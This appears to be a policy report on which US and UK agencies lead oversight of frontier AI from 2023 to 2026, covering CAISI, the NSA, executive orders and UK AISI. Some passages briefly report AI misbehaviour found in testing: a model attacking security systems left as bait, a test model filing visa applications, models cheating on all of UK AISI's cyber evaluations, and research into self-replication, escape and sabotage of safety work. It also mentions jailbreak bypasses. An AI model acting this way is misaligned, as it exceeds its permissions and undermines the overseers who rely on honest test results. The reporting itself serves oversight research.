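# Civilian or national-security agencies as lead overseers of frontier AI

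## What overseeing frontier AI involves, and which agencies could do it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments began to set up bodies to examine such models in 2023, and in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) counted seven jurisdictions with an institute of this kind or something close to it. There is less agreement on which part of the state should be in charge. The lead could be a civilian agency, meaning a body under a commerce, science, consumer or similar ministry, outside defense and intelligence. Or it could be a security agency, meaning a defense or intelligence body such as the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, which belongs to the Defense Department (now styled the Department of War).

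When a company has a new model that may be able to break into computer networks, the government has to settle who tests it, who decides what to do next, and who is told the result. The United States faced these questions in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic, an American AI developer, released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of partners working on cyber defense. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

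Amazon's researchers found the bypass, and Anthropic retested it and concluded that weaker models could do the same things. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center then tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. (The center began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, in June 2025, and took a new name, abbreviated CAISSI, in autumn 2026. This report calls it CAISI throughout.) Commerce made the decision to restrict access and later to relent. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government told the public even less. It had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis when Just Security's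 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared.

### Six tasks

Oversight of frontier AI covers at least six kinds of work: collecting intelligence on threats, testing models, setting standards, restricting release or access, responding to incidents, and informing the public. An agency can be well suited to one of these and unsuitable for another.

Collecting intelligence on threats means finding out who intends to do harm with AI and what rival states' models can do. Some of this intelligence depends on intercepted communications and secret sources, and a commerce or science agency has no authority to collect it. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, leads in setting priorities for work on foreign AI, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, an overview by Horizon, which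 places technical experts in federal offices. But plenty of useful intelligence isn't secret. CAISI, for example, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. AI companies can also see how people abuse their products, and Anthropic promised in June to show the government its threat reports before publishing them.

Testing is probably the oversight task most people have in mind. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and evaluators look for two dangers. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system on purpose. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers and users did not intend. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests for both on one model, GPT-6 Astra. To test for misuse, OpenAI measured how often the model refused attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work. Astra refused 91.5% of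 the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for misalignment, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking exercises and left the surrounding security systems within reach as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These are a developer's figures about its own product, obtained in simulated conditions, which is a fair argument for having someone else run such tests too. A benchmark of hacking skill is relevant to both dangers but can't settle either. It measures what a model could do to a network, not whether the model would attack one unasked.

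Setting standards means deciding in advance what counts as an adequate test, an adequate safeguard or an alarming result. In June nobody had done this for jailbreaks, the techniques that get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the jailbreak Amazon found was minor and Commerce evidently disagreed, but they had no agreed scale for judging it. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker must add and how easily someone could find it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that houses CAISI and helps industry write voluntary standards, would normally do this kind of work. The White House has also become involved. After a meeting on 3 December 2026, it announced that companies that had signed its AI accord would have minimum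 standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The government can restrict the release of a model, or access to it, by legal order or by informal pressure. The Commerce Department's June directive was a legal order, most likely issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security explains that if the department believes an activity may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, it may privately inform a company by letter that the activity needs a license. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but never so broadly, and one Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's authority, as Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reported. The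 government used only a request later that month, when it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of a new model to a small group of partners. OpenAI complied but objected that this should not become the long-term default, according to Fortune (2026). The difference matters for who should oversee AI because a court can review an order more readily than a request.

Incident response means learning that something has gone wrong, containing it, repairing the damage and pursuing whoever is responsible. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security, runs cyber defense for most of the civilian federal government, and the FBI investigates intrusions. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI under the Director of National Intelligence, joined them in October 2026 ("super intelligence" is the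 administration's word for AI). One of its vice chairs, a defense undersecretary, will build the system through which AI companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The force's first case did not obviously call for a military response, since it concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

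The last task is to tell the public what the testers found and how reliable those findings are. CAISI has done this for several foreign models, but civilian status does not guarantee it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the agency access to new models but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

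### What it means to lead

People who argue about which agency should lead often mean different things by "lead". It can mean convening the other agencies, dividing up the work and chairing the meetings. CAISI leads in this sense when it runs a task force on testing AI for national-security risks, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. Leading can also mean deciding, where something else depends on the agency's judgement. It can mean publishing the government's findings under the agency's own name, or answering to the legislature, whose committees may summon the agency's head, question its budget and ask why it let a model through.

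These do not have to coincide. The Super Intelligence Force convenes officials from across the government, but at its first formal meeting it did not discuss any new laws or rules. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

Descriptions of Executive Order 14409, which set up classified testing of models' cyber abilities on 2 June 2026, disagree about which agency leads. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, concluded that the order puts an intelligence agency in the lead role for evaluation. Horizon describes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA as joint leaders of the benchmark. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA first among the agencies responsible for the benchmark, but names the Treasury first for the voluntary arrangement for companies. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting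 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), supports more than one of these readings. Three departments build the test together, but the NSA Director alone, after consulting others, determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model", one that has passed the classified threshold. Whether the NSA is the sole lead therefore depends on whether leading means making that decision or organizing the work.

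A lead overseer convenes the other agencies, makes the deciding judgement on a model and is accountable for it. By that definition, the United States had no lead overseer in June. The NSA could judge a model's abilities and the Commerce Department could restrict the model, but neither was accountable for what the other did.

### How civilian and security agencies differ

Security and civilian agencies differ most plainly in their missions. A security agency tries to protect the state from its adversaries and gain an advantage over them. Civilian agencies serve commerce, science or consumers, but that does not make them neutral. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* officially describes CAISI's duties, which include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring US dominance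 of international standards. An agency with these duties has its own reasons to be lenient with American companies.

Whether an agency is a civilian or security body is a poor guide to its legal powers. Araujo and colleagues found that the first AI safety institutes, including the American one, had no regulatory powers, and CAISI still relies on voluntary agreements. But CAISI's parent department took the most forceful action against a model in 2026. The NSA has wide powers to collect foreign intelligence but almost none over what an American company may sell. Its new role under the executive order results only in a label, because the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

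Classified information is restricted by law to people who have a security clearance and a need to know. The United States classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much damage officials expect from its disclosure. A security clearance is the state's finding, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. Need to know means that an official has accepted that the person requires the specific information for a government task. A top-secret clearance therefore doesn't entitle a satellite engineer to see a classified AI benchmark, and a developer's staff may never see the test used on their own model. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, criticized the NSA's new role on these grounds. He argued that a company can decline to hand over its model but cannot decline the label, which rests on "a classified benchmark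 you can’t see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026).

Civilian agencies also keep secrets, mostly those of the companies they deal with, and the Commerce Department's June letter was as closed to the public as many intelligence documents. But anyone may request NIST's records under the Freedom of Information Act, and NIST must cite an exemption if it refuses. The NSA can refuse far more easily because a 1959 statute protects even unclassified information about its organization and activities.

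The House and Senate committees on science and commerce oversee NIST, largely in open hearings. The NSA answers mainly to the intelligence and armed services committees, which do much of their work in closed sessions, as well as to inspectors general and, for some kinds of surveillance, a special court. Closed supervision can be strict, but outsiders have little way to tell whether it is.

### The main American bodies

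Most of the American debate concerns six bodies. The table draws on Horizon's June 2026 overview, except for the Federal Trade Commission entry.

| Body | Where it sits | What it brings | Power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Commerce Department, within NIST | Unclassified evaluations, voluntary agreements with developers | None beyond those agreements |
| NSA | Defense Department | Foreign intelligence, deep technical cyber staff, classified testing | Can label a model; cannot block it |
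| CISA | Department of Homeland Security | Defense of civilian federal networks, guidance for critical infrastructure | Binding directives, but only for federal agencies |
| National Cyber Director | White House | Coordination of cyber policy, with a few dozen staff | None of its own |
| Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration | Cabinet department with a nuclear-weapons agency inside it | Supercomputers, classified facilities, experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | None over AI models in general |
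| Federal Trade Commission | Independent commission | Consumer protection and competition law | Can investigate companies and sue over unfair or deceptive practices |

Two of these are awkward to classify as civilian. The Energy Department is civilian, but its laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia design and maintain nuclear weapons and routinely handle classified work, so it could run secret tests without belonging to the military or the intelligence agencies. The National Cyber Director advises the President and has no laboratory or inspectors. By June 2026, CISA had lost about a third of its staff within a year and was on its third acting director, and Horizon reports doubts about its capacity to carry out its new duties.

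Other offices' involvement changes over time. The Treasury had very little to do with AI policy at the start of 2026, but by June it shared responsibility for the classified benchmark. Horizon attributes the current line-up of agencies to the models' advances in hacking. If the next alarming advance comes in biology, different agencies would probably take the leading roles.

### Securitization

International relations scholars have long discussed how the choice of agency depends on how people describe the problem. The best-known account is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They use "securitization" to mean recasting an issue as a security threat, which justifies exceptional powers and secrecy. Someone with authority first declares that something people value, such as the state or the economy, faces a threat to its existence. If the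 relevant audience accepts the claim, leaders can then act outside the ordinary rules of politics. They call a declaration that has not won this acceptance a "securitizing move".

The theory does not address whether a given threat is real. Ordinary politics can handle some real dangers, and the three scholars generally preferred to leave issues there, though they accepted that securitization is sometimes unavoidable. The theory helps explain why the way officials describe AI matters so much. The same model seems to belong with the NSA if they describe it as a cyberweapon and with the Federal Trade Commission if they describe it as a faulty product.

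The June directive had several marks of securitization. The government invoked national security, acted immediately and did not disclose its reasons, after promising for more than a year not to interfere with American AI models. Yet as far as outsiders can tell, it acted under an ordinary statute. A customer could challenge the directive in court, and the controls lasted 18 days. A civilian department issued the directive, so keeping oversight out of the security agencies would not by itself prevent AI policy from becoming security policy.

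## How testing in the United States moved toward the security agencies, 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. Biden's executive order on AI that year required NIST to write guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating capabilities that could cause harm, such as those useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons. NIST released a first draft of its guidance on misuse on 26 July 2024. In August, the institute announced its first research and testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

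### A civilian hub with classified partners

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, divided the work of testing among agencies (White House, 2024). It made the institute the government's "primary" point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. The institute was also to lead unclassified testing before release. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems acting on their own, and could extend to privacy, discrimination and free expression. The memorandum assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department.

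The security agencies had a large role in testing even then. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could help with offensive cyber operations. The National Nuclear Security Administration was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks, and the institute had to work with the Energy Department and Homeland Security on a plan for classified biological and chemical tests. The NSA therefore had a role in classified AI testing before the Trump administration's actions in 2026.

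The 2024 arrangement was civilian because test results went through the institute. Any agency that tested an AI system had to send its findings there within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on any recommended remedy. It also had to report to the President at least once a year on what the tests had found and whether the developers' fixes had worked. The institute could bring agencies together and relay their findings, but it could not issue a verdict that was binding on companies.

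In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The founding members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, they were to develop new tests and run risk assessments together, with the institute, which was part of a standards agency, as chair.

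### A new name and a quick change of directors

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as a turn away from "safety", a word NIST later also dropped from the name of a related consortium of about 280 organizations. The institute's work changed less than its name, as CAISI continued to test unreleased models and lead TRAINS. It also renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to suit the new administration's priorities.

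Pressure on CAISI grew in April 2026, when Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, a model it considered too capable in cybersecurity to release publicly. That month the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

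There are two accounts of why Burns was dropped. A Commerce official told Mitchell (2026), for *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go in a different direction, and her sources placed the change during Burns's onboarding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House removed him four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that this happened after White House officials realized he had worked for Anthropic, which was feuding with the administration. No published document settles the matter, but none of these accounts describes a role for the NSA or any other security agency. If Transformer and the Post are right, the removal is evidence of White House control over a civilian body.

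On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, which lets testers see what the underlying model can do. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and the agreements supported testing in classified environments. CAISI therefore had at least the contracts it needed for classified work a month before the President ordered three other bodies to build a classified benchmark.

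The NSA already had access to Mythos and was running its own tests before that order, according to American press reports cited in Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May, but he rejected the draft a few hours beforehand. He signed a revised version in private on 2 June. Most of the order concerns the defense of government networks, and section 3 covers the models. The text on the White House website is the best evidence of how the administration meant to divide the work.

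Three officials build the benchmark: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA Director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the Director of CISA. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for assessing a model's advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

Three other officials have only an advisory role: the White House Chief of Staff, acting through the National Cyber Director; the President's science and technology assistant; and the Commerce Secretary, acting through the Director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, the part of NIST that tested models.

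The NSA Director then makes the determination. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the science assistant, the Director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials. Commerce helps design the test but has no guaranteed role in this decision, and neither does the Treasury. The drafting is loose enough that "determination" could mean the choice of a threshold, the verdict on a particular model, or both, but in each case the NSA Director makes it. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its model's results.

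The rest of the scheme is voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". That release may come well before the public one. In return, the government has to protect the developer's secrets, including from its own insiders.

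The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure. The order also requires CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate. Still, early access to a very capable model is worth money, and the government now helps decide who gets it.

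Finally, section 3 does not authorize a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. This limit does not affect officials' powers under other laws, which is why the Commerce Department could impose export controls on Anthropic's models ten days later.

The rejected May draft was much like the signed order. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the lobbying firm BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the two documents "practically the same". BGR (2026) found two notable differences. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry had wanted to cut to 14. It also left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation chain, though it included the NIST Director, who works for the Secretary. The signed order added the Secretary above the Director, which slightly raised Commerce's rank but left NIST in an advisory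 role.

### The memorandum that replaced the 2024 division of labor

On 5 June, Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the use of AI by the defense and intelligence agencies. He addressed it to 15 officials, from the Secretary of State to the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Secretary is not among them, and neither NIST nor CAISI appears in the text.

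The memorandum's subject partly explains the omission. It is mostly about how security agencies buy and use AI, and Biden's memorandum had also kept the institute out of judging models for that purpose. One of its instructions is to rewrite the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, a task in which a standards agency has no obvious role.

Other provisions are closer to CAISI's work. The NSA, the Director of National Intelligence and the departments of War and Energy had 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI from theft. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff and running joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The NSA Director and the Director of National Intelligence also had to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. A developer could now work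 with the security agencies on testing and security without going through Commerce.

The shortest provision of NSPM-11, which "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum, may matter most for CAISI. It ended the President's instruction that made the institute industry's main contact, and it ended other agencies' duty to send the institute their results. CAISI did not lose the contact role entirely, because Lutnick had also given it that role, as NIST explained in May. But a cabinet secretary's designation does not bind the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies the way a presidential memorandum does.

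The following table compares who had which job under the two sets of documents.

| Task | October 2024 memorandum | June 2026 order and memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Main contact for developers | AI Safety Institute | No single agency |
| Cyber tests | Institute leads unclassified tests; NSA develops classified ones | Treasury, NSA and CISA build a classified benchmark; NSA Director decides |
| Biological and chemical tests | Institute leads unclassified tests; Energy, Homeland Security and the institute plan classified ones | No specific provision |
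| Nuclear tests | Energy Department | No specific provision |
| Passing on findings to developers | AI Safety Institute | Shared "as appropriate" |

CAISI and the Energy Department could continue testing for biological and nuclear dangers under their own authority, so the gaps in the right-hand column do not mean that the government stopped this testing. But the 2026 threshold depends on hacking ability alone, so a model that was poor at hacking and very good at designing pathogens would not be a covered frontier model.

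### The dispute with the National Cyber Director

The documents show who gained and lost formal roles, but there is little evidence of the motives beyond what unnamed officials told reporters. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report from the week after the order, which the Hindustan Times also published as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

People familiar with the matter told the Journal that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had instructed CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. White House officials had also told CAISI in May to take down its announcement of the three new agreements. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in evaluations. Its sources said some officials resented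 Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. Companies including OpenAI were lobbying for CAISI to keep its power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried instead that overzealous testing would slow the industry down, no matter who oversaw the testing.

On the record, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that many agencies contribute to the President's AI agenda, that they work closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Her statement neither confirms nor denies a quarrel. The removal of the announcement is more credible than the other claims, because Transformer also reported it and anyone could have noticed that the page was missing. The claims about who resented whom come entirely from people with a stake in the outcome.

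The winners were Cairncross, who works in the White House, and the Treasury, so it would be too simple to call this a takeover by the NSA. Commerce also had influence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) listed Lutnick among the people running AI policy in mid-June, when he had just signed the letter restricting Anthropic's models and was discussing access to advanced AI on the sidelines of the G7 summit. The technical experts at his testing center, CAISI, had much less influence, even with their civilian department in charge of the decision. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and that Fall received a briefing on its capabilities, but that these tests had little effect on the decision.

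On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the NIST Director and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director of CAISI while keeping his NIST job.

### How much money CAISI has

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, the amount Congress appropriates. Transformer's figure for 2026 is about $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The lower figure is the better guide to what CAISI can count on, because the loan runs out.

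The comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. According to the Associated Press, CAISI gets about one-eighth of the budget of UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so both comparisons imply a British budget between $80 million and $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff.

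CAISI's staff are few but well regarded, and include Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. But testing a frontier model takes enough staff and a lot of computing power. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that CAISI had far less of both than the big companies, and that the May agreements might help by bringing in more resources. CAISI's shortage of money made it easier to pass over, but does not explain why the NSA Director received the decision on covered models.

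### The NSA asks for all the models

The deadline for the classified benchmark and the voluntary program passed on 1 August. The administration did not publish the resulting framework, but in August it told leading developers that the program would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

On 27 August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an event in Maryland that the agency was talking to developers about getting "access to all the models". *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) first reported the remark. Because Kosiba is a named official who spoke in public, his remark is better evidence of the NSA's intentions than anything in the June reporting. It is weaker evidence of what the NSA had obtained because, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), he did not name any companies, confirm that a developer had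 handed over an unreleased model, or indicate whether the 30-day arrangement was fully running.

It is also unclear how much of the request was about oversight. Kosiba linked the talks to the voluntary testing program, but he also said AI was improving so fast that the NSA needed to acquire and use it more aggressively. Access could mean a subscription to a company's service, a copy of the model on government computers, or a tool for probing the security of classified networks. The NSA would be a customer in the first case, and a tester only if it examined the model for dangers. The June documents encourage both roles, and outsiders can't easily tell them apart.

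### The Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn, "super intelligence" replaced "AI" in CAISI's name and in the title of NIST's general AI page, *Super intelligence*. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of it.

Clayton leads the force with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. They report to the President and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent as members. Two of the four leaders come from civilian agencies, but none comes from the Commerce Department, which had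 led the government's AI testing for most of the previous three years.

The public text of the force's mandate is Trump's social media post. In it, he assigns the force to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. The force is also to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. This remit is much wider than the June order's benchmark for hacking, and it has no obvious connection to intelligence work. Clayton put the competition first, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," as quoted by Townhall (2026).

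Besides working on the warning system for breaches and jailbreaks, the force must recommend how the government could respond better, including with its existing powers. It also has 120 days to report to the President on the dangers and benefits of AI and to advise him on the federal government's role in oversight, according to Townhall. Counted from the announcement, the report would be due at the start of February 2027. An intelligence official will therefore lead the group that advises the President on who should oversee AI. But the force has no stated power to approve or block a model, and the NSA Director's authority over the threshold still comes from the June order.

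### CAISI moves closer to the White House

A week after the announcement, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays the report, which cites a White House official who attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official gave a friendlier account, saying that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier. That would have been around April, the month Burns was removed and before either of the June documents.

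On 8 November the Associated Press reported a similar but less formal arrangement. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the AP did not identify. This might be the arrangement The Information described, or an early stage of it. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI, so there is no official account of who now directs the center's work. Formally, CAISI remains part of NIST, with Raman as acting director.

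Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, saw the appointments of Clayton and Michael as part of a push to treat model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy. His reading fits those two appointments better than the reported change at CAISI. Much of what Commerce lost in 2026 went to the White House, where Kratsios runs a science office and Cairncross's office is not an intelligence agency.

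On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA spoke for the administration in a joint statement on cryptography. They announced that American AI companies had made discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. The three agencies had assessed the findings with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but they did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers (2026). Neither NIST, which sets the federal government's encryption standards, nor CAISI was among the agencies that issued the statement.

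## Where other countries place the job

Britain also moved its AI testers, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), closer to the head of government in 2026. UK AISI began in November 2023 under the science and technology ministry. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that ministry. The government announced in *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on 22 July, that UK AISI would go to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. By November, the institute's official page listed it there.

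The Cabinet Office is not a security agency, although it has long housed the staff of the National Security Council. It also has an interest in the spread of AI. The July changes made it responsible for getting the civil service to use AI, and set up an AI Taskforce at the center of government to pursue growth. Jade Leung, formerly UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, became both the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

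### What the renaming changed

Peter Kyle, then the UK's science and technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. Under the new remit, set out in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

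Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping two subjects. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained more clearly that other parts of his ministry would handle bias, through a grant competition and work on AI assurance. He kept misalignment in the institute's remit, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government could not ignore this.

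The AI Security Institute had probably never done much work on bias. Its list of posts since February 2024, *Updates on AISI's work*, has no title about bias or free speech, before or after the renaming. Its first published tests, in May 2024, already covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities. Since the renaming, it has also studied topics that few people would call national security: whether chatbots misinform voters, how much AI speeds up office work, why models flatter their users, and whether they disclose that they are AI when asked.

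The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, and AI's influence on people. The autonomous systems team studies whether a model could escape human control and whether it would be inclined to try. It built a 50-task benchmark to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. This kind of work has grown under the new name. By February 2026, an alignment research fund that the institute runs with partners had reached £27 million and picked its first 60 projects.

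The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence. AI Now, an American research group critical of the industry, took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning toward using frontier AI in defense. The published terms don't show this, since Kyle described the joint work as assessing what advanced models can do in sensitive areas of science. But a defense ministry could use such assessments for more than one purpose, and outsiders can't see what the laboratory does with the results.

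### Links to GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre

GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, is the nearest equivalent of the NSA. It includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises companies and the public on cyber defense. UK AISI works with both but is not part of either.

In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director of the UK AI Security Institute. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted closer partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, called the appointment a step toward security and defense "and away from safety".

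The second half of that forecast looks wrong. While Beaumont ran the institute, it published tests of whether Anthropic's models were misaligned, a study of whether models would sabotage safety research, and a finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. These publications don't rule out a larger classified program. Beaumont has since returned to GCHQ. Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who helped set up the institute, took over in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Descriptions of UK AISI as run by a former intelligence official are therefore also out of date.

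The NCSC link is easier to observe. When the institute built a simulated company network with strong defenses, the NCSC helped review the security design. Two OpenAI models broke into the network, and the institute published a technical report in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the report disclosed that a badly configured router had given the models a better starting position than the testers intended. In this case, the civilian institute ran the test and released the evidence, and the NCSC, the public arm of an intelligence agency, published a separate post with advice for British organizations.

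The institute acknowledges in its research agenda that it cannot publish all its methods and aims, and the agenda omits the details of its work on dual-use science. Its advisory board includes people from national security, and it shares findings with security partners and with the American government. Even so, in October 2026 it published two studies of biological AI tools, one of them on whether coding agents could rebuild such a tool from a published paper.

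### Testing without legal power

UK AISI can't make a company hand over a model. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers, nearly all of them American, and in September 2026 that dependence nearly left it unable to do its main job. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts a Politico report that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

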